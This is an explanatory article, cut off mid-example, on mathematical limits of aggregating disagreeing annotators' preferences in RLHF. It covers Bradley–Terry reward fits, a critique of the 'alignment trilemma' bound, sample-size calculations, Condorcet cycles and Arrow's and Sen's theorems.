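# Impossibility results for representing diverse human values in preference learning

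## How a model is trained on the preferences of people who disagree

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's judgements about which of two or more outputs is better. Developers use it where nobody can write down in advance what a good output is. For example, nobody can list the correct replies to a request for advice, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer. The people who make these comparisons for training, called annotators, often disagree, and training has to turn their conflicting choices into one system that answers everybody. Mathematical results, some from voting theory and some proved specifically for language models, show limits on how well any procedure can do this.

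The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a score to people's comparisons of outputs and then trains the model to produce high-scoring ones. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose between them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT model, gave the standard recipe for language models. Its datasets were small by present standards. InstructGPT used about 10,000 worked examples, comparisons on 33,000 prompts and a final training stage on 31,000 prompts, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

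Companies now train models in many more stages, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers takes a growing share of the computing. Human comparisons remain part of training. Anthropic says in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the training material. Companies have not disclosed how much of the comparison data in the newest models comes from people and how much comes from other AI systems acting as judges.

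### One prompt from start to finish

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a prompt from a real dataset that asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One response discussed the factors to consider in 356 words. The other said in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. Suppose that 70% of people prefer the long response and 30% prefer the short one.

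Both responses are samples from a starting model, which has already learned to answer questions rather than just continue a text. Such a model is a policy, which is a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The win probability of one response against another is the share of the population that prefers the first to the second, so the long response has a win probability of 0.7 against the short one.

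Next comes the reward model, a learned function that gives each response to a prompt a single number. Engineers usually build it from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs one score. To connect scores with choices they assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers response y to response y′ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

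The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compares this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

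Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the reward model pays a penalty, the logistic loss:

loss = log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response is far ahead and grows steadily when it is behind. In the necklace example, write d for the long response's lead. Seven comparisons in ten pull d up and three in ten pull it down, so the average loss is

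0.7 × log(1 + exp(−d)) + 0.3 × log(1 + exp(d)).

The loss is 0.693 at d = 0. At d = 2 it rises to 0.727, because the three dissenting choices add more to the loss than the seven agreeing ones subtract. The loss is lowest, at 0.611, when the predicted probability equals the observed share. This happens at d = log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so a 70/30 split among annotators gives the majority's choice a lead of about 0.85 points.

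In the last stage the policy itself changes. It produces responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want and a strong enough optimiser finds responses that score well without being good. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The new policy π maximises

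average reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical. A large β keeps the model close to where it began. (This is Lambert's convention. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, put β on the other side of the fraction, so that in their formulas a large β means more drift.)

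For an idealised policy that can take any shape, this problem has an exact solution. The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(r(y)/β). If the starting model gives the long and the short necklace answers equal chances and never says anything else, a lead of 0.85 points produces the following:

| β | Chance that the trained model gives the long response |
|---|---|
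| 2 | 60% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

At β = 1 the model happens to reproduce the split in the population. At β = 0.1 it almost never gives the short answer, although three people in ten prefer it. Engineers tune β to prevent problems during optimisation, but β also determines how often a minority gets the answer it prefers.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that a simple loss on the comparisons can train the policy directly, without a separate reward model. This method, DPO, solves the same optimisation problem as training with a reward model, so it combines people's choices in the same way.

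### Noise or disagreement

Two different populations could have produced the 0.85. In one, all annotators think the long response is somewhat better, but each picks it only seven times in ten because the judgement is close and people make mistakes. In the other, seven in ten annotators always want the long response and the rest always want the short one. The aggregate comparisons are the same in both cases, and so is the fitted score.

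RLHF was designed for the first population. Its methods assume a ground-truth reward that people's choices reflect "up to noise" (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*). Annotators are then interchangeable, because they are all measuring the same quantity. The 2017 paper even assumed a constant chance that a human makes an error, however large the difference in quality. Under this assumption, it is right to push the model towards the long response, since the 30% were mistakes, and more annotators would bring the estimate closer to the truth.

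If the second population is the real one, there is no common quantity to estimate, and adding annotators would only measure the 70/30 split more precisely. Training then settles a dispute, and whoever chose the loss function, the annotators and β chose how to settle it, whether or not they realized it.

Developers cannot tell from agreement rates alone which population they have. OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, who had taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The InstructGPT paper called these rates quite high, but they still leave a lot of disagreement to explain. Ignoring ties, 72.6% is the rate one would see if annotators split about 84 to 16 on every comparison. Either carelessness or settled differences of taste could produce that figure.

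Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagree, using two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. They called a pair diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding cases where everyone was indifferent or nearly so. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous prompts contributed to 20% and 22%, and outright errors in the responses to 14% and 24%.

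So most of the disagreement they examined looks like taste or ambiguity. The percentages are uncertain, because three of the authors labelled just 50 pairs from each dataset by hand and agreed only moderately about the causes, and nobody seems to have asked the annotators why they chose as they did. Still, the error category would have to be several times larger for disagreement to be mostly noise. The pattern also appears outside these two datasets. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a project with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, which found that preferences about AI behaviour are subjective and depend on context.

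*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) emphasizes a third possibility besides error about a shared truth and considered dissent: some annotators may have no stable preference about a given pair and choose one because the form requires an answer. This matters more for whether preferences are a good target than for how to combine the preferences people do hold.

In practice, much of the disagreement is lost before training starts. Many pipelines take a majority vote on each pair and keep only the winner, so a 70/30 split enters the data as 100/0. In the two-response example, the loss then keeps falling as the lead d grows, and only limits on the model or on the length of training stop that growth. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out examples with high disagreement altogether. Earlier work on annotation, reviewed in *Hidden Consensus*, found that majority voting can under-represent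 some social groups in the resulting labels.

Keeping every annotator's label helps less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues trained some Bradley–Terry reward models on majority labels and others on every annotator's label. The models trained on every label were less confident on all kinds of pairs. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the predicted probability for the favoured response fell from 0.79 to 0.67. But both sets of models favoured one response about as strongly on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. The result of 0.85 assumes that the split for each pair is known. In practice, a reward model is trained on a handful of votes per pair and has to estimate the split on pairs nobody has judged. It also gives each response a single score, so it cannot separately mark a response as divisive.

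### Strength of preference, and the choice of a rule

If the disagreement is real, the long response's lead of 0.85 points measures how large the majority was, rather than how much better that response is. Each comparison records which response a person preferred, but not how much the person cares.

Suppose each person gets some utility from each response, a number between 0 and 1 for how well it serves them. The 70% slightly prefer the long necklace answer, which gives them 0.6, to the short one, which gives them 0.5. The 30% strongly prefer the short answer, getting 0.9 from it and only 0.1 from the long one. If everyone votes honestly, the long answer wins 70 to 30, even though its mean utility is 0.45 and the short answer's is 0.62. The mean utility that people in the population get from a policy is its average welfare. If a policy sometimes gives one response and sometimes another, each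 person's utility is an average over the responses, weighted by how often each comes up. Halpern and colleagues call average welfare "utilitarian welfare" and treat it as a standard goal.

Maximizing average welfare is not the only possible goal. In an example adapted from their paper, one response gives everybody a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Average welfare is the same for both, though many would say the first is fairer. Averaging also assumes that a utility of 0.9 means the same for one person as for another, which many economists would not accept. Some datasets include information about the strength of preferences. MultiPref's annotators marked whether their choice was slightly or significantly better, and HelpSteer2's gave each response a score from 1 to 5, but the standard logistic loss uses neither kind of information.

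Any procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, choice or policy is an aggregation rule, and the study of such rules is social choice theory. Its modern form dates from the 1950s and the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, but people had been comparing voting methods since at least the eighteenth century. The choice of rule can decide everything. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

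| Number of voters | Their order, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three voting methods give three different winners from the same rankings. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its votes to those voters' second choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs goes through the head-to-head majorities from largest to smallest and ranks B first.

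Reward modelling is also a rule of this kind, but it has two complications that an election does not. First, voters in an election mark ballots with a fixed list of candidates, while a reward model learns from sparse comparisons and must extend them to responses, prompts and people outside the data. Second, the public interacts with the trained policy, which may not combine preferences sensibly even if the reward model does.

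People who apply social choice theory to AI training mainly want three things from a system. It should represent the diversity of the people it serves, not only the largest group (representativeness). Developers should be able to compute it with a feasible amount of data and processing (tractability). Annotators, alone or in organised groups, should not be able to steer the result by misreporting their preferences (robustness). Each of these demands has its own impossibility results, with their own assumptions. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) combines all three in the alignment trilemma, the claim that no RLHF design can maximise them all at once.

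## The claim that no system can be representative, tractable and robust at once

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) put forward the alignment trilemma in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, a position paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. People who train models often complain that safer models tend to be less fair, that serving a diverse population takes too much computing, and that hardening a system against attack tends to strengthen the majority's biases. Sahoo and colleagues think the trilemma causes all three problems.

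The paper's abstract contains the words "we prove", but the body is more modest. The main claim is labelled "Informal Trilemma Statement", and the limitations section describes the supporting calculations as "complexity sketches" whose worst-case reasoning may be too pessimistic for particular settings. The authors still answered yes when the conference's standard checklist asked whether they gave complete proofs. No fuller proof seems to have appeared since the first version of 23 November 2025. ResponsibleFM (2025), the workshop that accepted the paper, announced its decisions four days after the submission deadline and keeps its reviews private. Many of the narrower results about preference learning are theorems with assumptions that a reader can check, whereas the trilemma is an argument that depends on each of its steps being sound.

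The name also refers to other sets of three. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, apply it to optimization, fidelity to values and robust generalization. They use it as a checklist and state that it is not an impossibility result. *The Alignment Trilemma* applies it to direct alignment, preserved capabilities and "meta-alignment".

### The definitions and the bound

Each of the three properties has a definition. A system is ε-representative if it gets the population's average value right to within ε:

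|estimated average value − true average value over the population| ≤ ε

If values run from 0 to 1, then ε = 0.01 allows an error of one hundredth of the scale. A system is δ-robust if its failures stay within a tolerance δ under adversarial perturbations (changes that somebody makes in order to cause trouble) and under distribution shift (use on prompts or people unlike those in training):

failure under any permitted disturbance ≤ δ

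Strategic misreporting by annotators is a narrower problem with theorems of its own. Finally, a system is tractable if the samples and operations it needs grow no faster than some polynomial:

samples and operations ≤ a polynomial in the size of the problem

If d is 50, d³ is 125,000, while 2^d is about 10^15. Resource use that grows as d³ counts as tractable, but growth as fast as 2^d doesn't.

The central bound then concerns a global population, with ε at most 0.01 and δ at most 0.001. Under those demands, Sahoo and colleagues put the number of operations at 2^d or more, up to a constant, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a context. The fuller expression is of order

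κ · 2^d / (ε² · n · δ),

where κ is a multiplying factor and n a measure of scale.

The supporting argument is that each pair of these properties is in tension. Representativeness makes tractability harder to achieve because a developer has to hear from many kinds of people about many kinds of situation. Robustness does too, because a guarantee has to hold for every disturbance an adversary might choose, and the possibilities multiply with each new feature of the context. Representativeness and robustness conflict because a common defence against bad data is to discount answers that look unusual, which include the honest answers of a small minority.

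None of these tensions can be a strict impossibility, because if two of the properties already excluded each other, the third would be irrelevant. The trilemma needs a weaker reading, in which each pair takes a lot of resources to achieve and all three together take more than anyone has. The claim about all three has to rest on the factor 2^d.

Sahoo and colleagues estimate that companies currently collect between 10^3 and 10^4 samples from homogeneous pools of annotators, while true global representation would take 10^7 to 10^8. They put the current error in representativeness at about 0.3 and estimate that meeting both tolerances would take between 10^16 and 10^51 operations. In their view, developers have already chosen, without much discussion, to keep tractability and some robustness and to give up representing everyone.

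They propose deliberately relaxing one of the demands. A developer could represent the population more coarsely, guard against a narrower set of disturbances, or accept resource requirements that grow faster than any polynomial. They also suggest asking users more questions where users disagree, modelling groups and individuals separately, and building on MaxMin-RLHF, a method that trains for the worst-off group.

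### An accurate average can hide a minority

Suppose a policy gives 90% of people a utility of 0.9 and the other 10% a utility of 0.1, for an average of 0.82. If the developer estimates 0.82, the error is zero, so the system is ε-representative for every ε, even though a tenth of the population gets almost nothing. The criterion depends only on the accuracy of the estimate, so a system that everyone dislikes would also pass if its developer estimated its average utility exactly.

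The problem with averages gets worse when opinion is almost evenly split. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) imagine a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the more popular response leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, while giving each response in proportion to its support leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. The average satisfaction rate is 51% under the first policy and 50.02% under the second.

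The definition requires much less than the word "representative" suggests. An accurate average takes few resources to obtain, so this weak definition doesn't help the argument. It would have helped if even an accurate average were out of reach, because every stronger kind of representation would then be out of reach too.

### How many people it takes

The standard tool here is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the mean of a random sample is likely to stray from the mean of the whole population. Draw m people at random and let each of them give a policy a value between 0 and 1. The chance that their mean misses the population's mean by ε or more is at most

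2 · exp(−2mε²).

Setting this to 0.05 for 95% confidence and solving for m gives m = ln(40)/(2ε²). With ε = 0.01, that is 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 people after rounding up. The result doesn't depend on population size, so a random sample of 18,445 people would be enough for one country or for the whole world.

Other demands can be priced in the same way:

| What the developer wants to know to within 0.01 | People needed |
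|---|---|
| Average value of one policy, 95% confidence | 18,445 |
| Average value of one policy, 99.9% confidence | 38,005 |
| Average values of a million policies, 95% confidence in all of them together | 87,522 |
| Average value of one policy in each of 542 separate groups, 95% confidence for each | about 10^7 |
| Average value of one policy in each of 5,422 separate groups, 95% confidence for each | about 10^8 |

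Evaluating a million policies takes less than five times as much data as evaluating one. The calculation allows each policy a millionth of the 5% chance of error, but the data needed grows only logarithmically as that allowance shrinks. Nobody has to be asked about each policy if a policy's value means how often it agrees with people's choices. Once someone has chosen between two responses, a computer can check any number of policies against that choice.

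Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, extends this to infinitely many candidate policies. Each sample in his model is one person's judgement on one issue. He shows that the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension of the candidates, divided by ε². The VC dimension measures how flexible the candidates are. It is the largest number of yes-or-no questions on which the candidates can between them produce every possible pattern of answers. For a large neural network it may be enormous, so a company can't get a usable sample size from the theorem. But the number of samples needed grows with the flexibility of the candidates, and the number of people in the world has no effect on it.

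Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, asked how many randomly chosen voters a pollster needs to name the winner that the full electorate would choose, assuming that changing the result would take at least a fraction ε of the votes. As with averages, the sample size doesn't depend on the number of voters under either the Borda count or plurality voting. For the Borda count, it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and with 1/ε². For plurality voting, where each person names one favourite, it doesn't depend on the number of candidates. If one vote could change the winner, the pollster would have to count everybody. Each voter in the sample also ranks all the candidates, which nobody could do for all the responses a language model might give.

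### Where ten million could come from

The last two rows of the table reach Sahoo and colleagues' figures by changing the requirement. If a developer must know the average to within 0.01 in each of about 540 to 5,400 groups, and samples each group separately, the total is 10^7 to 10^8 people. If the 95% confidence has to cover all the groups together, about 220 to 1,800 groups are enough to reach the same totals. Accuracy within each group is a sensible requirement, and closer to what most people mean by representation. But the definition doesn't include it, and the number of people needed still grows only roughly in proportion to the number of groups.

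*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset whose annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour. At those rates, and assuming five minutes per comparison, 10^8 comparisons would cost between $230 million and $750 million. That is expensive for a dataset, but "intractable" has a different technical meaning.

Separate sampling also wastes data when one model is meant to serve all the groups, because what the model learns from one group often helps with the others. Suppose the candidate models have a VC dimension of 1,000 and there are 1,000 groups. Learning each group from scratch would take on the order of 1,000 × 1,000/ε² samples in total. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) gives a method that needs roughly (1,000 + 1,000)/ε², since the number of groups is added to the VC dimension instead of multiplied by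 it.

*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) goes further by allowing collections of groups that overlap and may be infinite. The goal is one predictor that does nearly as well on every group as the best simple model for that group. The algorithm needs about (d_G + d_H)/ε² samples, where d_G and d_H are the VC dimensions of the groups and of the simple models, and it calls a model-fitting routine polynomially many times. It therefore gives every group a rigorous guarantee using polynomial resources. Okoroafor also proves that, under mild conditions, no method can use substantially fewer samples, even with unlimited computing.

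Three conditions limit what this means for RLHF. The predictor has to be able to tell from its input which groups are involved, so that it can treat them differently; no amount of data will produce a single reply that suits two groups who want opposite things. The guarantee is also weaker for small groups, because it weights each group by its size. Getting the same accuracy inside every group that makes up at least 1% of the population raises the general bound by a factor of 10,000, or by a factor of 100 if each input belongs to a limited number of groups and a computer can list them. Finally, the result assumes that the model-fitting routine exists, although Okoroafor shows that the joint fitting problem can be hard even when fitting the groups and fitting the models are each easy.

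### Who is in the sample

The estimate that current systems rest on 10^3 to 10^4 samples doesn't distinguish between people and comparisons. The Community Alignment dataset contains over 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries, so the estimate fits its number of annotators but not its number of comparisons.

Collecting more comparisons from the same people doesn't make up for having too few people. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on how far a reward model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the whole population. The bound depends on how much the model's errors vary between comparisons made by the same person, and on how much its average error varies between people. Asking each annotator more questions reduces the contribution of the first but not the second, so with a fixed number of annotators the bound never falls to zero. For a fixed budget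 of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a new, randomly drawn person. Companies do more or less the opposite; in Community Alignment, for example, the average annotator made about 65 comparisons.

Still, if they were a random sample, 3,603 people would be enough to estimate the average value of one policy to within 0.023 at 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. Sahoo and colleagues put the present error at 0.3, and a random sample of 21 people would be enough to stay within that at the same confidence. If the error really is that large, a shortage of samples can't be the main reason.

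A more likely reason is that annotators, who work for data-labelling companies in a few countries, aren't a random sample of any population. If they value a policy 0.1 more highly than the public does, the error in the estimate will approach 0.1 as a company hires more of them. The paper's criticism of homogeneous pools is therefore better founded than its criticism of the number of annotators. Community Alignment partly addresses this with subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity for each country, though balance on three characteristics doesn't make a sample random.

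### Where the exponential comes from

Sampling people takes little work, so the factor 2^d comes from contexts instead. A context can be described by d yes-or-no features, such as whether the user is a child, whether the question concerns medicine, or whether the conversation is in Hindi. These features have 2^d combinations, about a billion for 30 features and 10^15 for 50. If knowing the right behaviour in one combination doesn't help predict the right behaviour in any other, a developer has to examine every one, and the work grows exponentially with d.

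Under that assumption, a model could not apply what it learns in one context to another. Machine learning works only because contexts are related. For example, a model that can talk sensibly to a child about medicine in English already has most of what it needs to do so in Hindi.

The number of weights grows with the number of features, at a rate that depends on how the features combine. If each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount of reward, 50 features need 50 weights. If every pair of features can also have its own adjustment, the count rises to 1,275. It reaches 2^50 only if every combination of features can have an effect that the smaller combinations within it don't predict.

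For the simplest of these cases there is a theorem. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features. In a language model, the network without its final layer can supply the features. After N comparisons, the error in the fitted weights is at most of order

√((d + log(1/p)) / N),

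where p is the allowed chance of failure. Holding the error fixed, doubling d roughly doubles the data needed.

The result assumes that all annotators share one true reward and that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and it measures the error only in directions that the data cover. The restriction to covered directions can be serious. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which a policy that picks the response with the highest fitted reward stays at least 0.1 short of the best policy on average, however much data there is. The fitted reward for a rarely seen response may be far too high, and the policy then chooses that response. A cautious version, which marks down responses with little data behind them, avoids this and restores the good rate.

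Real preferences are surely messier than a weighted sum. The true complexity probably lies between d and 2^d, and nobody has shown that it is close to 2^d.

The exponential requirement is most plausible for robustness. An adversary looks for the worst context, which a random sample can easily miss. For a weighted sum, the adversary can find it in d steps by setting each feature to whichever value does more harm. Neural networks have no such shortcut in general, so a guarantee that covers every possible input to a large one could well require too much computation to be practical.

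The bound does not depend on disagreement between people. A system built for a single person whose judgements in different contexts are unrelated would still have 2^d contexts to check, so it would need the same exponential amount of work. The bound therefore isn't a result about the diversity of human values, whatever it establishes about guarantees against adversaries.

### Reading the formula literally

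Another problem with the expression κ · 2^d / (ε² · n · δ) is that n is in the denominator, so the bound shrinks as n grows. If n counts people, a larger population is easier to represent. If it counts comparisons, enough data would make the bound negligible. Neither fits a claim that global scale makes alignment intractable.

The size of the bound depends almost entirely on d, and there is no agreed way to measure d for the prompts that people give a language model. With κ = 1, the stated tolerances of 0.01 and 0.001, and n equal to eight billion people, the bound is 0.00125 × 2^d operations. It doesn't exceed one operation until d reaches 10. At d = 50 it is about 1.4 trillion operations, which a modern graphics card can perform in well under a second, but at d = 150 the computation would be infeasible. The paper's range of 10^16 to 10^51 operations corresponds to a difference of about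 116 in d if everything else stays fixed.

The paper also gives a resource requirement of |A|·|H|/ε², where |A| and |H| are the sizes of two sets. This expression is polynomial in those sizes because it grows in proportion to each. It can be exponential only if one of the sets is exponentially large in some other quantity, as the set of all possible responses is in the length of a response. In that case, it again matters whether a developer has to deal with every member separately.

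Ordinary lower bounds, by contrast, have to rule out every possible method. Bhattacharyya and Dey prove one in a few lines. Any method that reliably names the winner can distinguish an electorate in which 51% prefer A to B from one in which 49% do. This is the same as telling apart two slightly biased coins, which is known to take on the order of log(1/p)/ε² tosses, where p is the allowed chance of error. The same proof confirms that better algorithms can't remove the 1/ε² in the sample sizes above.

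Lower bounds can also be proved for alignment in particular. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, Nayebi considers a group of agents, including humans, who must approximately agree on a set of objectives. He proves that with enough agents or enough objectives, some communication overhead is unavoidable, however much computing power the agents have. This theorem concerns the exchange of information between agents and doesn't imply the trilemma, but it has the defined problem and the proof that the trilemma lacks. The sketch from Sahoo and colleagues makes it plausible that checking contexts one at a time is intractable, but it doesn't show that every method has to check them that way.

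### What survives

A conditional version of the claim is true. If one context provides no information about any other, and a system must have a guarantee against an adversary in each context, then the resources it needs grow exponentially with the number of features that describe a context. This is not very surprising, and it applies to a worst case that resembles neither human preferences nor how models learn them.

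The description of the trade-offs is more useful than the bound. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between recruiting a wider range of annotators and testing against more attacks, and filters meant to remove malicious feedback can also remove feedback from minorities. Sahoo and colleagues want companies to disclose how they have made these choices by reporting their estimated error in representativeness across demographic groups, the robustness they can certify against named adversaries, and how they divide their spending on alignment. Reporting the error for each group is better than using the measure in their own definition, because it would expose the neglected tenth that an average conceals.

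They also worry that developers will cite computational intractability as an excuse for biased systems. That excuse isn't valid for the kind of representativeness they define, because a company can achieve it with about 18,000 randomly chosen people.

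## Why one ranking cannot satisfy everyone's judgements

A developer who asks enough randomly chosen people can learn almost exactly how the public divides on any pair of responses. But for some populations, no single set of scores fits those divisions.

The smallest example has three responses and three groups of equal size. One group ranks the responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet.

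In the Bradley–Terry model, a win probability of 2/3 (odds of 2 to 1) corresponds to a lead of log 2, so A should lead B by log 2, B should lead C by log 2, and C should lead A by log 2. But the leads of any set of scores cancel out round a circle:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

The observed log-odds add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses this calculation to show that no reward model can match all three comparisons. The best reward model scores the responses equally and predicts 1/2 for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that could predict 2/3 each time.

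Because the scores are equal, training leaves the model unchanged for any value of β, so the two-thirds majorities have no effect.

The groups don't have to be equal in size. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* that these three rankings produce a cycle whenever each group is smaller than half the population. They also show that the cycle can be invisible in the data. If annotators never compare A with C, the fitted model ranks A first and C last. With three equal groups, it predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do.

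### Arrow's theorem

Fitting scores is only one way to combine rankings, and a better method might seem to avoid the problem. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that none does once there are three or more options. He considered rules that take everybody's ranking and return one ranking for the group, and he set five conditions:

- The rule works for any rankings that people might hold.
- Its result is a proper ranking. It orders every pair, and if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
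- If everyone prefers A to B, the rule puts A above B (unanimity).
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how each person orders A and B. Opinions about C make no difference (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single person is a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

No rule meets all five conditions. The proof starts with a decisive group and shrinks it until one person is left who is still decisive. A group is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the result agrees with them, whatever everyone else thinks. The whole population is decisive by unanimity.

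A group is decisive over every pair of options if it can get even one option ranked above another when everyone outside the group prefers the reverse. Suppose it can do this for A over B. Suppose also that its members rank A first, B second and C third, while all the outsiders put B above both A and C. The collective ranking has A above B by assumption and B above C by unanimity, so it must have A above C. But the outsiders could order A and C either way, and by independence only opinions about A and C affect how that pair is ranked. The group therefore decides between A and C by itself. Similar steps extend its power to every other pair.

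We can split a decisive group into two parts and use Condorcet's three rankings. The first part ranks A, B, C, the second part ranks B, C, A, and everyone outside the group ranks C, A, B. The whole group prefers B to C, so the result has B above C. If the result also has A above C, the first part has prevailed against everyone else, because nobody else prefers A to C. If not, C is at least level with A, so B is above A, and only the second part prefers B to A. In both cases a smaller group has prevailed alone on one pair, which makes it decisive. Repeating the split leaves a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

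Arrow's result prompted decades of work on weaker conditions. Conitzer and colleagues summarize this work as showing that, in general, a rule that uses only rankings can avoid dictators, small ruling groups and people with vetoes only if independence is weakened.

### What the Bradley–Terry fit gives up

RLHF also weakens independence, though not by design. A reward model accepts any data and gives every response a number, so its output is always a proper ranking. Under ideal conditions, where the developer knows every win probability, all pairs count equally, and each response can have any score, the fitted scores rank the responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is its average win probability against the other candidate responses.

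The proof is short. Write p(y, z) for the share of people who prefer y to z, and σ for the logistic function. Raising r(y) a little changes the loss in proportion to

sum over the rivals z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z)].

At the minimum this sum is zero for every response, so each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. Now add 1/2 to both totals, as if y had also tied with itself. The predicted total becomes f(r(y)), where

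f(t) = sum over all responses z of σ(t − r(z)).

This f is the same function for every response, and it rises with t because each of its terms does, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry were among those who later rediscovered it.

Unanimity still holds under these conditions. If everyone prefers A to B, then anyone who prefers B to a third option C also prefers A to C. A therefore does at least as well as B against every other option, and it beats B head to head.

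Independence doesn't survive. Suppose three annotators rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. Each row below gives one response's win probabilities:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

A majority prefers A to each rival, by 60 to 40, which makes A the Condorcet winner. But B has the highest Borda score, so the reward model ranks B first. Solving the equations gives B a reward about 0.31 points higher than A's, and C a reward about 1.24 points lower than A's. The model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although only 40% do. If the starting model is equally likely to give each of the three responses and β is 0.1, the trained model answers with B about 95% of the time.

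Suppose the two dissenting annotators move C to last place, so they now rank B, A, C. Nobody has changed how they rank A against B, but A's Borda score rises to 0.8 while B's stays at 0.7, so A moves into first place. The order of A and B therefore depends on where annotators rank C, even though nobody prefers C to B.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), which proposes a rule that can choose at random between responses, gives the same example with colours instead of letters and calls the outcome counterintuitive. B isn't obviously the wrong answer, though. Every annotator ranks B first or second, while two in five rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours the compromise that no group strongly objects to, and mention the standard complaint that it rewards blandness.

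### Sen's theorem and the right to decide

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applied Arrow's theorem and a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to RLHF. Sen's theorem doesn't assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it still applies when that condition is dropped.

Sen wanted people to have the final say on matters that concern only themselves. He proved that no rule can handle every set of rankings, respect unanimity, and also give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each. His own example was about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and it adapts easily to an AI assistant that might swear. Ann dislikes swearing. She would most like the assistant to swear at nobody, but she would rather put up with it herself than have it encourage Ben. Ben enjoys swearing, and he enjoys the thought of Ann hearing it even more:

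| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | swears at nobody | swears only at Ann | swears only at Ben |
| Ben | swears only at Ann | swears only at Ben | swears at nobody |

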